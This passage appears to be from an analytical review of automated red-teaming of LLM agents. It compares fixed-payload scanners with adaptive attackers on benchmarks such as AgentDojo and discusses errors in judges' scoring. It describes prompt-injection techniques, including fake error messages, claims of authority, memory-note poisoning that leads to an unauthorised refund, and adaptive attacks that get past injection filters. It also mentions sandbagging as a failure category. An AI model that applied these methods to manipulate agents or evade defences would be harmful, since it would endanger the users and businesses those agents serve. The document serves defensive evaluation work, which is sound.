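Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

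In this example with invented values, a script and an agent each make 1,000 attempts on the shop's assistant. The script's judge marks 20% of the script's attempts as successful, and the agent's judge marks 25% of the agent's. Measured against hand labels, the script's judge has a sensitivity of 0.63, as in the worst case at Fujitsu, and a specificity of 0.95. The agent's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

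For the script, the true rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.58, or about 26%. For the agent, it is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. So the script succeeded more often, although its reported rate was lower. It had about 259 real successes, of which its judge detected 163, and 37 false alarms brought the reported total to 200. The agent had about 176 real successes and its judge detected nearly all of them, but a third of its 250 reported successes were false alarms.

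These rates are per attempt. False alarms distort ASR@k more, particularly when the tool stops at the first apparent success. Suppose the agent makes up to ten attempts on a scenario it can't break. With a specificity of 0.90 and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. After a false alarm, the tool would report the scenario as broken and stop testing it. To correct ASR@k, the formula above needs error rates for whole scenarios, so a tester has to label the outcome of each scenario as a whole.

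### When the correction misleads

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The estimate becomes less stable as the denominator approaches 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator.

Even for the script's judge, with a denominator of 0.58, the corrected rate could be far off. If the judge's specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the script's true rate would be about 19% and its lead over the agent would almost disappear. In a sample of 60 failed attacks, that difference in specificity amounts to three more misjudged replies. Reversing a ranking because of a correction therefore requires a fairly large labelled sample.

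The same judge can also have different error rates on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first system it misses more successes, and on the second it raises more false alarms, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

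*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. The researchers ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies to a gradient-based attack, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of them also labelled every reply by hand, marking 48 as successful attacks. The following values are calculated from the number of misses and false alarms for four of the judges.

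| Judge | Misses, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The last three are models trained to recognise harmful text or harmful compliance. The list of refusal phrases caught more of the successes than two of them did. Specificity matters a great deal when attacks rarely work. The list had a specificity of 0.97, but so few attacks succeeded that 27 of the 68 successes it reported were false.

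The two models had similar results under human labelling, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Llama 2 looked weaker than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but stronger under OpenAI Moderation (3.5% against 7.7%). Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the HarmBench classifier's misses involved Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks on Llama 3 and 5 of 22 on Llama 2. OpenAI Moderation, by contrast, wrongly flagged refusals from Llama 3 that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

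Applying the correction with one pair of error rates for both models makes the HarmBench result worse. Pooling the labels from both models gives the values in the table, and the formula then returns 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3. The gap is larger than before and still in the wrong direction. Each model needs its own error rates because, as *Bias and Uncertainty* warns, a shared calibration sample introduces bias into a comparison between models.

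False-alarm rates can also differ between attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks built on strings of nonsense may produce confused replies, which common judges tend to mistake for successes. An adaptive attacker could also have a higher false-alarm rate, because wrong verdicts can steer its search towards messages that produce more of them. Comparing a script with an agent therefore requires a labelled sample from each, even if they share a judge.

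### Which findings still hold

For *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), two of the Fujitsu researchers and new colleagues ran 25 of garak 0.13.2's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They collected about 23,000 replies and had both garak's default judges and a general model judge, Grok-4.1, mark each one. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

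To find out which judge was right when they disagreed, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, check the 22 disputed categories. The default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The study calls these figures "accuracy", which is a little generous because GPT-5.2 is also a language model and could make the same mistakes as Grok. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the attack as a success and the researcher didn't, often because the target had decoded only part of a hidden message.

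The 2024 finding that scanners' judges are often wrong therefore still held for a much later version of garak. Model-based judges also still did better on average, but garak's default judges did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. One of the four tests whether a model reproduces memorised text (88% against 79%), and text matching is a sensible way to recognise a known passage.

The errors are also very uneven, which casts some doubt on the worst figure from 2024, the 26% error for context and continuation prompts. In garak's Misleading category, where the prompts contain false claims, the default judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on only 2% of replies, so the success rate it reported was close to 100% minus GPT-5.2's. In 2024, the hand-labelled sample for all 2,852 context and continuation prompts consisted of 90 prompts from Misleading and one other group. That category also included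 garak's Continuation attacks, for which the default judge and Grok-4.1 disagreed on just 1.3% of replies in 2026. The 26% error may therefore reflect Misleading more than the category as a whole.

Replacing only the few default judges where a change helped most raised agreement from 72% to about 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all the default judges added $5.25 and gave slightly lower agreement than replacing 17, because some of the defaults were better than their replacements.

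garak's developers now test detectors on labelled data as well. The file in which they publish the results has a field for the share of real hits that a detector finds and another for the share of harmless replies that it passes, which are its sensitivity and specificity. These could go straight into the correction formula as a first estimate. They don't exist for every detector, though, some of the labels come from language models, and the shop's assistant may phrase its refusals unlike anything in the labelled data.

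The 2024 success rates may no longer hold. Both garak and PyRIT have changed a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the four-tool comparison with current versions. These rates are best left out of any argument about which tool to use today.

Hand-labelled comparisons may also understate how hard judging is. Brokman and colleagues kept only replies with a clear outcome, while the audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed. Two people labelled 240 replies and settled their differences, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear replies. The audit was a harder test than an ordinary scan, but a judge's verdict matters most on borderline replies.

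Some of the ambiguity comes from how success is defined, and no judge can remove it. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one model judge scored replies from 1 to 5. With the same scores, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

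Testers don't need to hand-label every reply, however. All eight judges in that experiment agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes. A good use of a tester's spare day is to run several judges and read the replies on which they disagree, along with a small sample of the rest.

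## Controlled experiments on the same targets

Success rates are easiest to compare when the tools attacked the same target in the same scenarios and the same judge scored them. AgentDojo, the set of agent tests that supplied AutoPI's baseline, makes this possible. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office suite. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the attack achieved its goal.

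Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI and three other attackers on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that also wrote AutoPI's attacks. This is probably the most useful experiment so far for comparing scripts with agents, because AutoPI's phases can run separately and one of them works very much like a script.

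### AutoPI's three phases

AutoPI starts with a seed, a fixed payload that comes with AgentDojo. In the shop, this would be an email that presents the $500 refund as an important note from the employee, to be handled before the rest of the inbox. Only the goal and the names change between scenarios.

If the seed fails, AutoPI sweeps through PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injection techniques from *SoK* (2026), by the same two researchers. PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of the goal or where the text is hidden. Its six classes correspond to six steps in how a model processes a text: reading it, working out who wrote it, recognising an instruction, weighing the reasons to comply, judging the situation and choosing a form of reply. An email disguised as an error message from the order system misleads the model about who wrote it. An email that makes the refund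 part of a story changes the apparent situation. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, the attacker model receives a definition and usually an example, and writes one short line for the scenario.

Refinement then goes back to the lines that failed. The attacker model receives its recent failed rewrites with a diagnosis of each, and writes another variant in the same style. For example, if the assistant ignored a fake error message, the next email contains a different fake error message rather than a story.

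A tester can combine these phases as they like. AutoPI stops work on a scenario at the first success, so the attempt counts in the table are maximums. The table also includes two of the rivals, CtH and AutoDojo. CtH, from *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is an attacker model trained in advance against other targets. AutoDojo, from the paper of the same name (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps a ranked list of the injections it has tried and uses a language model to diagnose the list and write the next injection.

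| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Without the office suite | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 |
| Seed, then sweep | 133 | 24.4% | 50.8% | 26 |
| Seed, sweep and refinement | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| Seed, then refinement of the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |
| CtH | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | 99, plus 5 replays | not run | 62.2% | 21 |

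The number of attempts differs because Damianakis and Psounis tried to equalise the amount of computation. They used AutoPI's longest sweep as the baseline and included CtH's training in its total. The match was only rough, as the short sweep used about a third of the baseline and AutoDojo used about three times its share. The technique counts come from longer runs, in which CtH had 100 attempts per scenario.

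### What enumeration and adaptation each added

In how much it adapts, the sweep is much closer to a script whose payloads a model writes in advance than to an agent. It works through a list in a fixed order and stops at the first success, but otherwise the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The attacker model's input includes the document in which its line will appear, but no diagnosis of earlier failures.

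This near-script found far more kinds of weakness than the seed, raising the number of working techniques from five to 26, although it broke only 230 scenarios. Refining the seed broke almost three times as many scenarios but found only 20 techniques, and 99% of the refined seed's successes kept at least one technique from the original.

Adaptation had the larger effect on the success rate. This is clearest in the office suite, which has 560 of the 949 scenarios and was harder to attack than the others. Based on the percentages, the seed alone succeeded in two or three of those 560 scenarios, while rewriting it in response to failures succeeded in about 309, or 55%.

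So enumeration mostly brought breadth and adaptation mostly brought success, but refinement also added breadth, taking the seed from five techniques to 20. The gap in breadth also depended on the number of attempts. After 100 attempts per scenario, the sweep had reached 24 techniques and refinement of the seed had reached 20. Refinement of the seed found no new techniques after that, while the longer sweep went on to reach 31.

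A tester who can do two runs can use both the longest sweep and the refined seed. Together, they broke 70.6% of scenarios with 32 techniques. Adding the sweep raised the success rate by only about two percentage points over refining the seed alone, but it contributed 12 more techniques.

CtH is an extreme case of the opposite tendency. More than 99% of its successes claimed authority, and 95% argued that the assistant had an obligation to act. Its 84% success rate is alarming, but training the assistant on those successes would mostly teach it to distrust one sort of email. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which training on attacks clustered around two templates raised the model's ASR on an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

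### How good was the script?

The 10.4% in the table comes from one template, tried once per scenario. It shows how AgentDojo's standard attack performs, but it's a poor estimate of how a script-driven tool such as garak would perform, because garak sends many different texts. Nobody ran a library of 133 stock payloads, which might have done much better than the single template.

Besides its attempts, the sweep had an advantage over any stock library because its attacker model had access to both the user's task and the goal. In the shop, that information would include the request the employee had just made to the assistant to clear the inbox. A library payload has to work without it.

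The script did even worse on a second benchmark, IPI Arena, but the result is weak evidence about scripts. IPI Arena has 41 scenarios and comes with 95 attack strings for 28 of them. Damianakis and Psounis reused AgentDojo's seed instead of replaying those strings. The seed broke none of the 41 scenarios, while AutoPI's longest sweep broke 14, CtH broke 15, and PIMiner, which draws on a reusable library of strategies, broke 16. This shows that a template written for one set of tasks may be useless on another, but not how the 95 strings, which people wrote for these scenarios, would have compared with an adaptive search.

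The experiment also has no arm that separates the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. With refinement, AutoPI makes up to four attempts at each sub-technique instead of one, so some of the rise from 24.4% to 42.9% must come from the extra attempts. Three new emails of the same type might well help even if the attacker model got no information about why the earlier one failed. Resending an identical email would add little, because the researchers set the target to pick its most probable word each time.

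### Rewriting and feedback, separated

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They also used AgentDojo, but with a much smaller target, Qwen3-4B. Their six fixed templates include a bare statement of the goal, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake system note and a fake task update. Their attacker, TrajRed, rewrites the same six templates for each scenario.

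TrajRed learns from the agent's actions, not just from whether the attack succeeded. Each attacker's goal comes with a reference path, the series of tool calls that would achieve it. If the path has K calls and the agent makes the first M of them in order, the progress score is

R = M / K

In the shop, the path might be to look up an order, look up the payment, issue the refund and send a confirmation. An email that gets the assistant to complete only the first two steps scores 2/4, or 0.5. An email the assistant ignores scores 0. A test that recorded only success would count both emails as failures.

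To train the attacker model, Zhu and Yang had it write ten versions of each template for each training scenario, and they ran every version against the agent. They then compared versions of the same template in the same scenario and trained the model to prefer the one that had gone further along the path. They left out pairs with a gap below 0.1 and gave more weight to pairs with wider gaps. They used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one.

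They tested the result on 141 scenarios that they had kept out of training. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the success rates were:

| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates, average of six | 12.2% |
| Best single template | 21.3% |
| Model rewrites the templates, before any training | 28.0% |
| Same model, trained on success or failure alone | 37.0% |
| TrajRed, trained on progress | 41.8% |

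TrajRed's advantage over the average template is 29.6 points, and more than half of it (15.8 points) was present before the attacker model had learned anything from the target. Much of the apparent benefit of an adaptive attacker may therefore come from text that a person or model wrote for the scenario. A script can also use such text if a model writes its payloads before the run.

However, TrajRed's attacker model receives the reference path, which shows which tools the assistant has and in what order to call them, while the fixed templates contain only the goal. Zhu and Yang defend this as realistic for a company testing its own agent, which seems fair, but the 15.8 points therefore reflect extra information as well as better writing.

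The results also vary a lot between environments:

| Environment | Test scenarios | Best fixed template there | TrajRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 29 | 31.0% | 29.3% |
| Slack | 16 | 50.0% | 77.1% |
| Travel | 14 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Office suite | 82 | 4.9% | 16.9% |

In banking, one fixed template did slightly better than TrajRed. The same template reached only 25.0% in Slack, where a different template was best, so a tester would have to know in advance which one to use or send them all.

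A script-driven tool would normally send all six templates, but the published rates cover one template at a time and allow only rough bounds on the combined rate. Sending all six would break about 29% of scenarios on average across the environments if the templates overlapped as much as possible in the scenarios they broke, and about 61% if they overlapped as little as possible. TrajRed's 41.8% is an average over its six rewritten templates, so sending all six of those would break at least that share and probably more. The advantage of feedback over a whole library of templates remains unknown, even in this experiment.

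The target is also rather weak. Zhu and Yang give two figures for how often it completes ordinary tasks without any attack, 30.8% and 54.0%, and don't explain the difference. An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks will also often fail at the tasks an attacker sets. The smallest model they tested (0.6 billion parameters) had an ASR of only 0.1%, but completed only 10.2% of ordinary tasks. TrajRed's ASR was also much lower, at 18.7%, on a larger model of the same family (14 billion parameters). Its success on Qwen3-4B is a poor guide to how it would do against a current commercial assistant.

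### Attackers that learn before the test

After training, TrajRed doesn't read the target's replies. CtH didn't read them in the AutoPI comparison either, where it wrote all 100 injections for each scenario before the first one reached the target. CtH had the highest success rate in that comparison, but it worked like a script during the test and had received all its feedback earlier, from other targets.

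The training itself needs some care. Yin and colleagues began with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as the attacker and used reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each success. This fails against a strong target because there is nothing to reward. The attacker writes a group of K injections for the same scenario and learns by comparing those that worked with those that didn't. If each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains at least one of each is

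1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten injections per group and a 20% chance that each one succeeds, 89% of groups contain at least one success the attacker can learn from. At a 0.1% chance, only 1% of groups do, and at zero none do.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a series of increasingly hard targets, moving up only when it could occasionally break the next one. They tested it on AgentDyn, a newer set of 560 injection scenarios. An attacker trained directly on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never succeeded. One trained first on GPT-5 nano, then on GPT-5.6 Luna and finally on Terra broke 45.0% of scenarios within ten attempts. Leaving out Luna reduced this to 1.6%. The attacker trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub scenarios, where it did best, breaking 58.3%. It broke 31.7% of the unseen shopping scenarios.

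Without further training, the same attacker broke 35.5% of scenarios on Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, within ten attempts. After training with feedback from Muse Spark, it broke 82.3%. The method's developers reported both figures, but the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same, so the gain must come from the additional training.

For a tester, the choice between buying a script and running an agent is less clear-cut, because a trained attacker can produce a batch of payloads that anyone can save and send in a fixed order. On AgentDojo, CtH broke 42.6% of scenarios with its first attempt, about four times as many as the standard seed. But training the attacker adds expense. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that it would have taken about 78 hours of GPU time if all the targets had run on their own hardware. The actual cost was probably higher, because Yin and colleagues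 trained against paid commercial models.

### Counting techniques with the searcher's own list

AutoPI's lead in coverage is clearly weak evidence, because AutoPI takes the techniques it tries from PIAtlas, which also defines what counts as a different technique. A tool that works through a list is bound to do well when its developers score it against the same list.

Damianakis and Psounis used three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 to label the techniques in every attacker's successful injections. Each run saw only the text, and a technique counted if at least two runs found it. An intended technique therefore did not count for AutoPI unless it was found in the text. Among the sweep's successful injections, 78% contained the intended technique.

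The researchers also compared the attackers at equal numbers of successes, since more successes mean more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's longest sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. This reduced AutoPI's lead over the best rival from nine techniques to two or three. The comparison slightly disadvantages AutoPI, because many of its successes are exact copies of the seed. When the researchers left out the scenarios that the seed had broken, the gap widened to 26.0 against 20.8.

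In another check, which did not use the taxonomy, the researchers replaced each injection's goal with a placeholder, converted the remaining text into a vector (an embedding) and measured the average distance between vectors. Over all scenarios, the average was 0.47 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner, but with a second embedding model PIMiner's was larger. When the researchers excluded the scenarios that the seed had broken, AutoPI's average was larger with both models.

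The sweep seems to find a wider variety of attacks, but the counts of 31 and 22 techniques overstate the difference. Two details of the counting affect the comparison in opposite directions. The labelling model's safety filter blocked some texts, which excluded about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of CtH's and slightly lowered the number of techniques that could be counted for either. The count also includes only the first success in each scenario. AutoPI stopped at that point, so it never tried its later techniques there. CtH made all 100 attempts in every scenario, and its later successes might have added techniques that were not counted.

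No single attacker succeeded with every technique. Six techniques, including encoding and switching languages, worked only for AutoPI. Fragmentation, rewording and emotional appeal worked only for other attackers, although AutoPI's list of techniques included all three.

### Search under a fixed query budget

The tension between success and coverage also appears in an experiment on a model that had no tools to attack. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several methods the same number of queries against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Their own system starts from curated seeds, has a language model write further attacks for each category of failure, and then mutates those that work best. They counted distinct failures in six categories, such as leaking data, misusing tools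 and deliberately underperforming. Coverage of these categories isn't comparable with coverage in PIAtlas, because they are kinds of harm and PIAtlas lists ways of wording an attack.

| Method | Failures found | Categories reached, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, full system | 47 | 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attacker | 23 | 6 |
| Fixed templates | 18 | 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 |
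| Random prompts | 5 | 4 |
| Adaptive search without the coverage rule | 44 | 2 |
| Adaptive search without the diversity rule | 39 | 4 |

Fixed templates found failures in all six categories, though in one category they found only one. The full adaptive search found more failures in every category.

The last two rows concern rules in the full system that force the search to visit every category and avoid near-duplicates. Without the coverage rule, the system found almost as many failures (44), but all of them were in two categories, which the total alone would not show. This agrees with AutoPI's results in a very different setting. Adaptive search becomes narrow when only success counts, and an explicit list of things to try can keep it broad.

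The adaptive system also depended on its fixed material. Without the curated seeds, it found 28 of the 47 failures, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Raising the limit from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 increased the total only to 49, and removing the limit increased it only to 52.

These numbers are less trustworthy than AutoPI's because no program checked the outcomes. The developers' own detector scored the replies with 89% accuracy, and experts confirmed the findings. Some of the categories are also hard to judge. For example, one published case of data leakage consists of realistic personal details that the model had apparently made up.

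The templates also came from public collections of jailbreaks and safety tests, while the adaptive system had seeds and instructions for each of the six categories, so the comparison was not quite even. One table in the paper gives 35 failures for the system without its mutation step, but another gives 42 for what seems to be the same configuration. Mutation therefore added 12 failures if the first figure is right, or five if the second is. Because mutation is the step that uses feedback, the experiment leaves the value of feedback quite uncertain.

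### Defences and stronger targets

Fixed payloads do worst against defences built to stop them. Damianakis and Psounis report that, in the best-known demonstration, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences. Published attack success rates had been near zero for most of the twelve. As Ma and colleagues point out, people often helped create the adaptive attacks, so the result is stronger evidence for adaptation than for automated agents.

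AutoDojo runs without human help. Its only feedback is how many times an injection succeeded across several user requests, and it has no access to the requests themselves. This makes its task harder than AutoPI's, which can write a different text for every request, and may partly explain AutoDojo's lower success rate on AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo on GPT-4o mini against five defences that had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack close to zero. It got past all of them at least some of the time except Progent, which restricts what the agent may do. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, the ASR rose from zero to 28.0%. If a filter has been trained to recognise a familiar template, its score against that template is poor evidence of how it will respond to new wording.

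Progent and two similar defences also did well when Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful injections against them. In 351 scenarios that the undefended model had failed, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again. AutoPI had written these injections for a target without the defences, and they were replayed unchanged. An attacker that adapted to each defence would do at least as well, so these figures are a minimum for the risk.

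Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets whatever the agent reads determine what it does, as in "Work through the inbox." A comparison that used only precise requests, such as "Refund $20 on order 118," could make both script-driven and agent-driven tools look weaker than they would be in the shop.

Scripts and agents can perform almost equally against a robust model. Damianakis and Psounis repeated their experiment on 97 sampled scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The fixed seed succeeded in four scenarios, AutoPI's longest sweep with refinement in six, and CtH and PIMiner in five each. AutoDojo succeeded in four of the 57 scenarios it could run, the same number as the seed.

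The researchers describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its adaptive rivals', a difference of one or two scenarios here. Every AutoPI run starts with the seed, so AutoPI can't break fewer scenarios than the seed does, and comparing the two isn't a test of independent tools. Adaptation and enumeration together broke two more scenarios than the seed alone, using about 44,500 calls to the target instead of 97. If either scenario involved something like an unauthorised refund, the extra calls might have been well worth making. But two successes are far too few to show that the agent's advantage on Qwen3.6-35B carries over to stronger models.

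## Open-ended searches for unknown flaws

In the AgentDojo experiments, every attacker started with a goal from the benchmark. Testers often have no complete list of goals. The shop's owner knows that an unauthorised $500 refund would be bad, but may never have considered what else a hostile email could make the assistant do. Open-ended searches leave more of the choice of goals to the attacker, and papers describing them often call the results novel. A finding can be new in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence.

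| What is new | Example in the shop | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of a known technique | Another sad story about a kettle, with an instruction hidden in it | No existing library contains the text, and a reliable judge confirms that it works |
| The technique | A way of misleading the model that no published list describes | A check against the known techniques, and a test in which the attack fails once the tester removes the new element |
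| The path through the application | A delivery note, which the assistant reads while looking up an order, leads to a refund | A trace from the untrusted text to the harmful action, proof that the action took place, and a record of the paths already known |
| A defect the maintainer didn't know about | The refund system never adds up a customer's earlier refunds | Confirmation from the maintainer, preferably with a fix |

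The evidence takes more work to gather from the top row to the bottom, but the rows aren't a strict ranking. A very old trick can expose a defect the maintainer had never heard of, while a new technique may only obtain a refund that the tester could have gotten by simply pleading.

### Searching for new paths

ASPIRE, a system from Google and Michigan State University, looks for paths. As He, Mitra and colleagues explain in *ASPIRE* (2026), it begins with reconnaissance, reading the agent's specification and tool descriptions before it runs any attack. It lists the places where outsiders can put text, the tools that bring such text to the agent (access tools) and the tools that change something (action tools). From these it builds a graph of how untrusted content might reach an action. A typical path is

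E → T → O → R → A → S

where E is the environment that holds the injected text, T is the access tool, O is what the agent then sees, R is its planning, A is the action and S is the resulting change. At first, every link is a guess. Test results then mark links as supported, blocked, conditional or exhausted. In the paper's illustration, text in a calendar entry reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and a third, into the agent's memory, was still untested.

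Two language-model "experts" use the graph to propose tests. The explore expert proposes tests for consequences that the search hasn't yet produced. The exploit expert takes a confirmed success and changes the entry point or the method. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds, so a run has at most 128 tests. Each test is a triple (C, M, E) of a consequence, an injection method and an environment. Another model then writes the payload and an innocent user request that will lead the agent to read it.

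Rules are used to determine whether the consequence occurred, for example by checking which tool the agent called, what details it passed, and whether the outside effect followed. The run's record must also link the injected text to the result. A language model identifies where failed tests stalled, but it can't confirm a vulnerability by itself.

A fixed payload list may have no entry for such a path, as the shop example shows. Suppose the shop's assistant can also add notes to a customer's record. On Monday, it receives an email that leads it to save a note saying a manager has approved a large refund. The email contains no request for money, and the assistant pays none. On Thursday, the customer sends an ordinary complaint about a kettle, and the assistant reads its own note and refunds $500.

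The 200 library emails have a slot for the tester's goal, which could be "save a note", but only if the tester thought of it. A judge that checked the ledger on Monday would also have missed the email that did the damage. ASPIRE would start from the note-writing tool. It could then build a test with the false approval as the consequence, customer email as the environment and an imitation business record as the method. Its evaluator has a separate category for lasting changes that could affect the agent's later decisions.

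Two of the published cases resemble this one. In a simulated Slack workspace, the attacker's text in the title of an empty channel led the agent to invite an outsider to the workspace. In a GitHub workflow, a comment laid out as a configuration table led the agent to add an outsider's access key to the user's account.

### What ASPIRE found

He and colleagues mainly tested agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the same model was the attacker and the agent planned and acted in a single loop, 52.4% of ASPIRE's tests succeeded in AgentDojo's environments and 37.8% in AgentDyn's. With three weaker or cheaper attacker models, the rates ranged from 15.9% to 42.3% across both benchmarks and two agent designs. The headline figure of about 50% therefore comes from the best attacker model on the easier benchmark. It also isn't comparable with AutoPI's success rates, because ASPIRE chooses its own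 tests and its exploit expert favors ones that resemble earlier successes.

The paper's claim to cover 98.4% of tools also needs qualifying, because it refers only to the access tools (60 of 61). Harm happens through the action tools, and ASPIRE succeeded with 52 of those 90, or 57.8%. On AgentDyn, where an action often requires several earlier steps, it succeeded with only 27 of 63. However, it found a way in through all 27 environments, and model usage cost between $0.23 and $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability.

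ASPIRE found 96 unique vulnerabilities, counting each distinct triple as one. The 96 covered 43 consequences but only six injection methods, so the search was much better at finding paths than techniques. The count is also generous, because the same consequence reached by two methods counts as two vulnerabilities, even though a single repair might remove both.

In the ablation that Damianakis and Psounis cited, explore-only search found 81 unique vulnerabilities, while exploit-only search found 24 but had a somewhat higher attack success rate. The full system, which used both experts, found more unique vulnerabilities and had a higher attack success rate than either search alone.

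It is harder to tell how much the graph contributed. He and colleagues also ran a free-form attacker, a general-purpose agent that could probe the target and revise its tests but had no graph or structured search. It scored 0.0% in all 14 combinations of attacker model, benchmark and agent design. Two published search tools, VeriGrey and AgentXploit, never exceeded 0.7%, although VeriGrey had reached 67.8% on AgentDojo with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as both attacker and target. Without its graph, ASPIRE fell to 0.0% in all seven test domains. Replacing the two experts with one general model reduced its AgentDojo rate only to 34.7%.

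He and colleagues conclude that the graph is a prerequisite for finding these paths, but their comparison changes the user requests as well as the search method. The baselines had to use the benchmarks' fixed requests, while ASPIRE wrote its own. In the Slack case, the user asks the agent to look for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks, and the planted text is an onboarding record. For purchases, refunds and similar commitments, ASPIRE's instructions require the user's request to authorize the action. Ma and colleagues' results on open-ended requests suggest that this difference alone would give ASPIRE a large advantage. The flaws may still matter, because employees do write requests like "deal with whatever is pending".

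The zeros without the graph are also puzzling. The search should do worse without it, but it can still write both the request and the payload, so it might be expected to succeed occasionally. Perhaps the other components barely function without the graph's output, in which case the ablation provides little evidence about what a model could find by itself.

The baselines had too few successes for He and colleagues to include them in the diversity and cost analyses, so ASPIRE's breadth, unlike AutoPI's, was not compared with that of other methods. ASPIRE's findings count as new paths in simulated applications, and there is good evidence that the harmful actions took place.

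### Paths without an attacker

A chain of tool calls can also cause harm without any hostile text. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, searched a simulated set of 30 services with 914 tools for chains in which an agent does damage while carrying out an innocent request.

A language model lists what each tool requires, what it changes and what harm it could do. The system links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second requires. Creating a document, for instance, supplies the document a sharing tool requires, but reading one doesn't supply permission to share it. The resulting graph has 29,367 links. The search starts at a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows links backwards at random for up to 12 steps. A model then turns this path into a scenario, with a user request and a starting state for every service involved.

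In one case, the user asks the agent to reconcile a customer's disputed subscription and post a summary for the billing team. The agent collects the customer's address, payment history and support tickets, then posts them in a Slack channel that the company shares with an outside collections agency. A tool that relies on a payload library has nothing to send here, because the disclosure results from an ordinary request.

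Across four target models, 192 of X-AgentRed's 1,000 scenarios ended in harm, compared with 105 for STAC and 27 for TRACE, two earlier methods. Both earlier methods rely on a language model to decide which tools to combine. On average, STAC used 13.9% of the available tools and TRACE used 23.7%, compared with 41.5% for X-AgentRed.

Most of X-AgentRed's lead came from enumeration. Random walks on the graph, with no feedback from earlier scenarios, led to harm 18.0% of the time. Variations on the successful walks led to harm 27.7% of the time, and repaired versions of the blocked ones did so 15.5% of the time. This fits AutoPI's results, in which working through an explicit list of techniques broadened coverage.

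Adaptation within each scenario may have mattered more. After the opening request, the system writes each follow-up message in response to what the agent does. The judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn of only 11 of the 1,000 scenarios. Jung and colleagues caution that this result doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive prompting, but a script that sent only the opening requests would probably have found much less harm.

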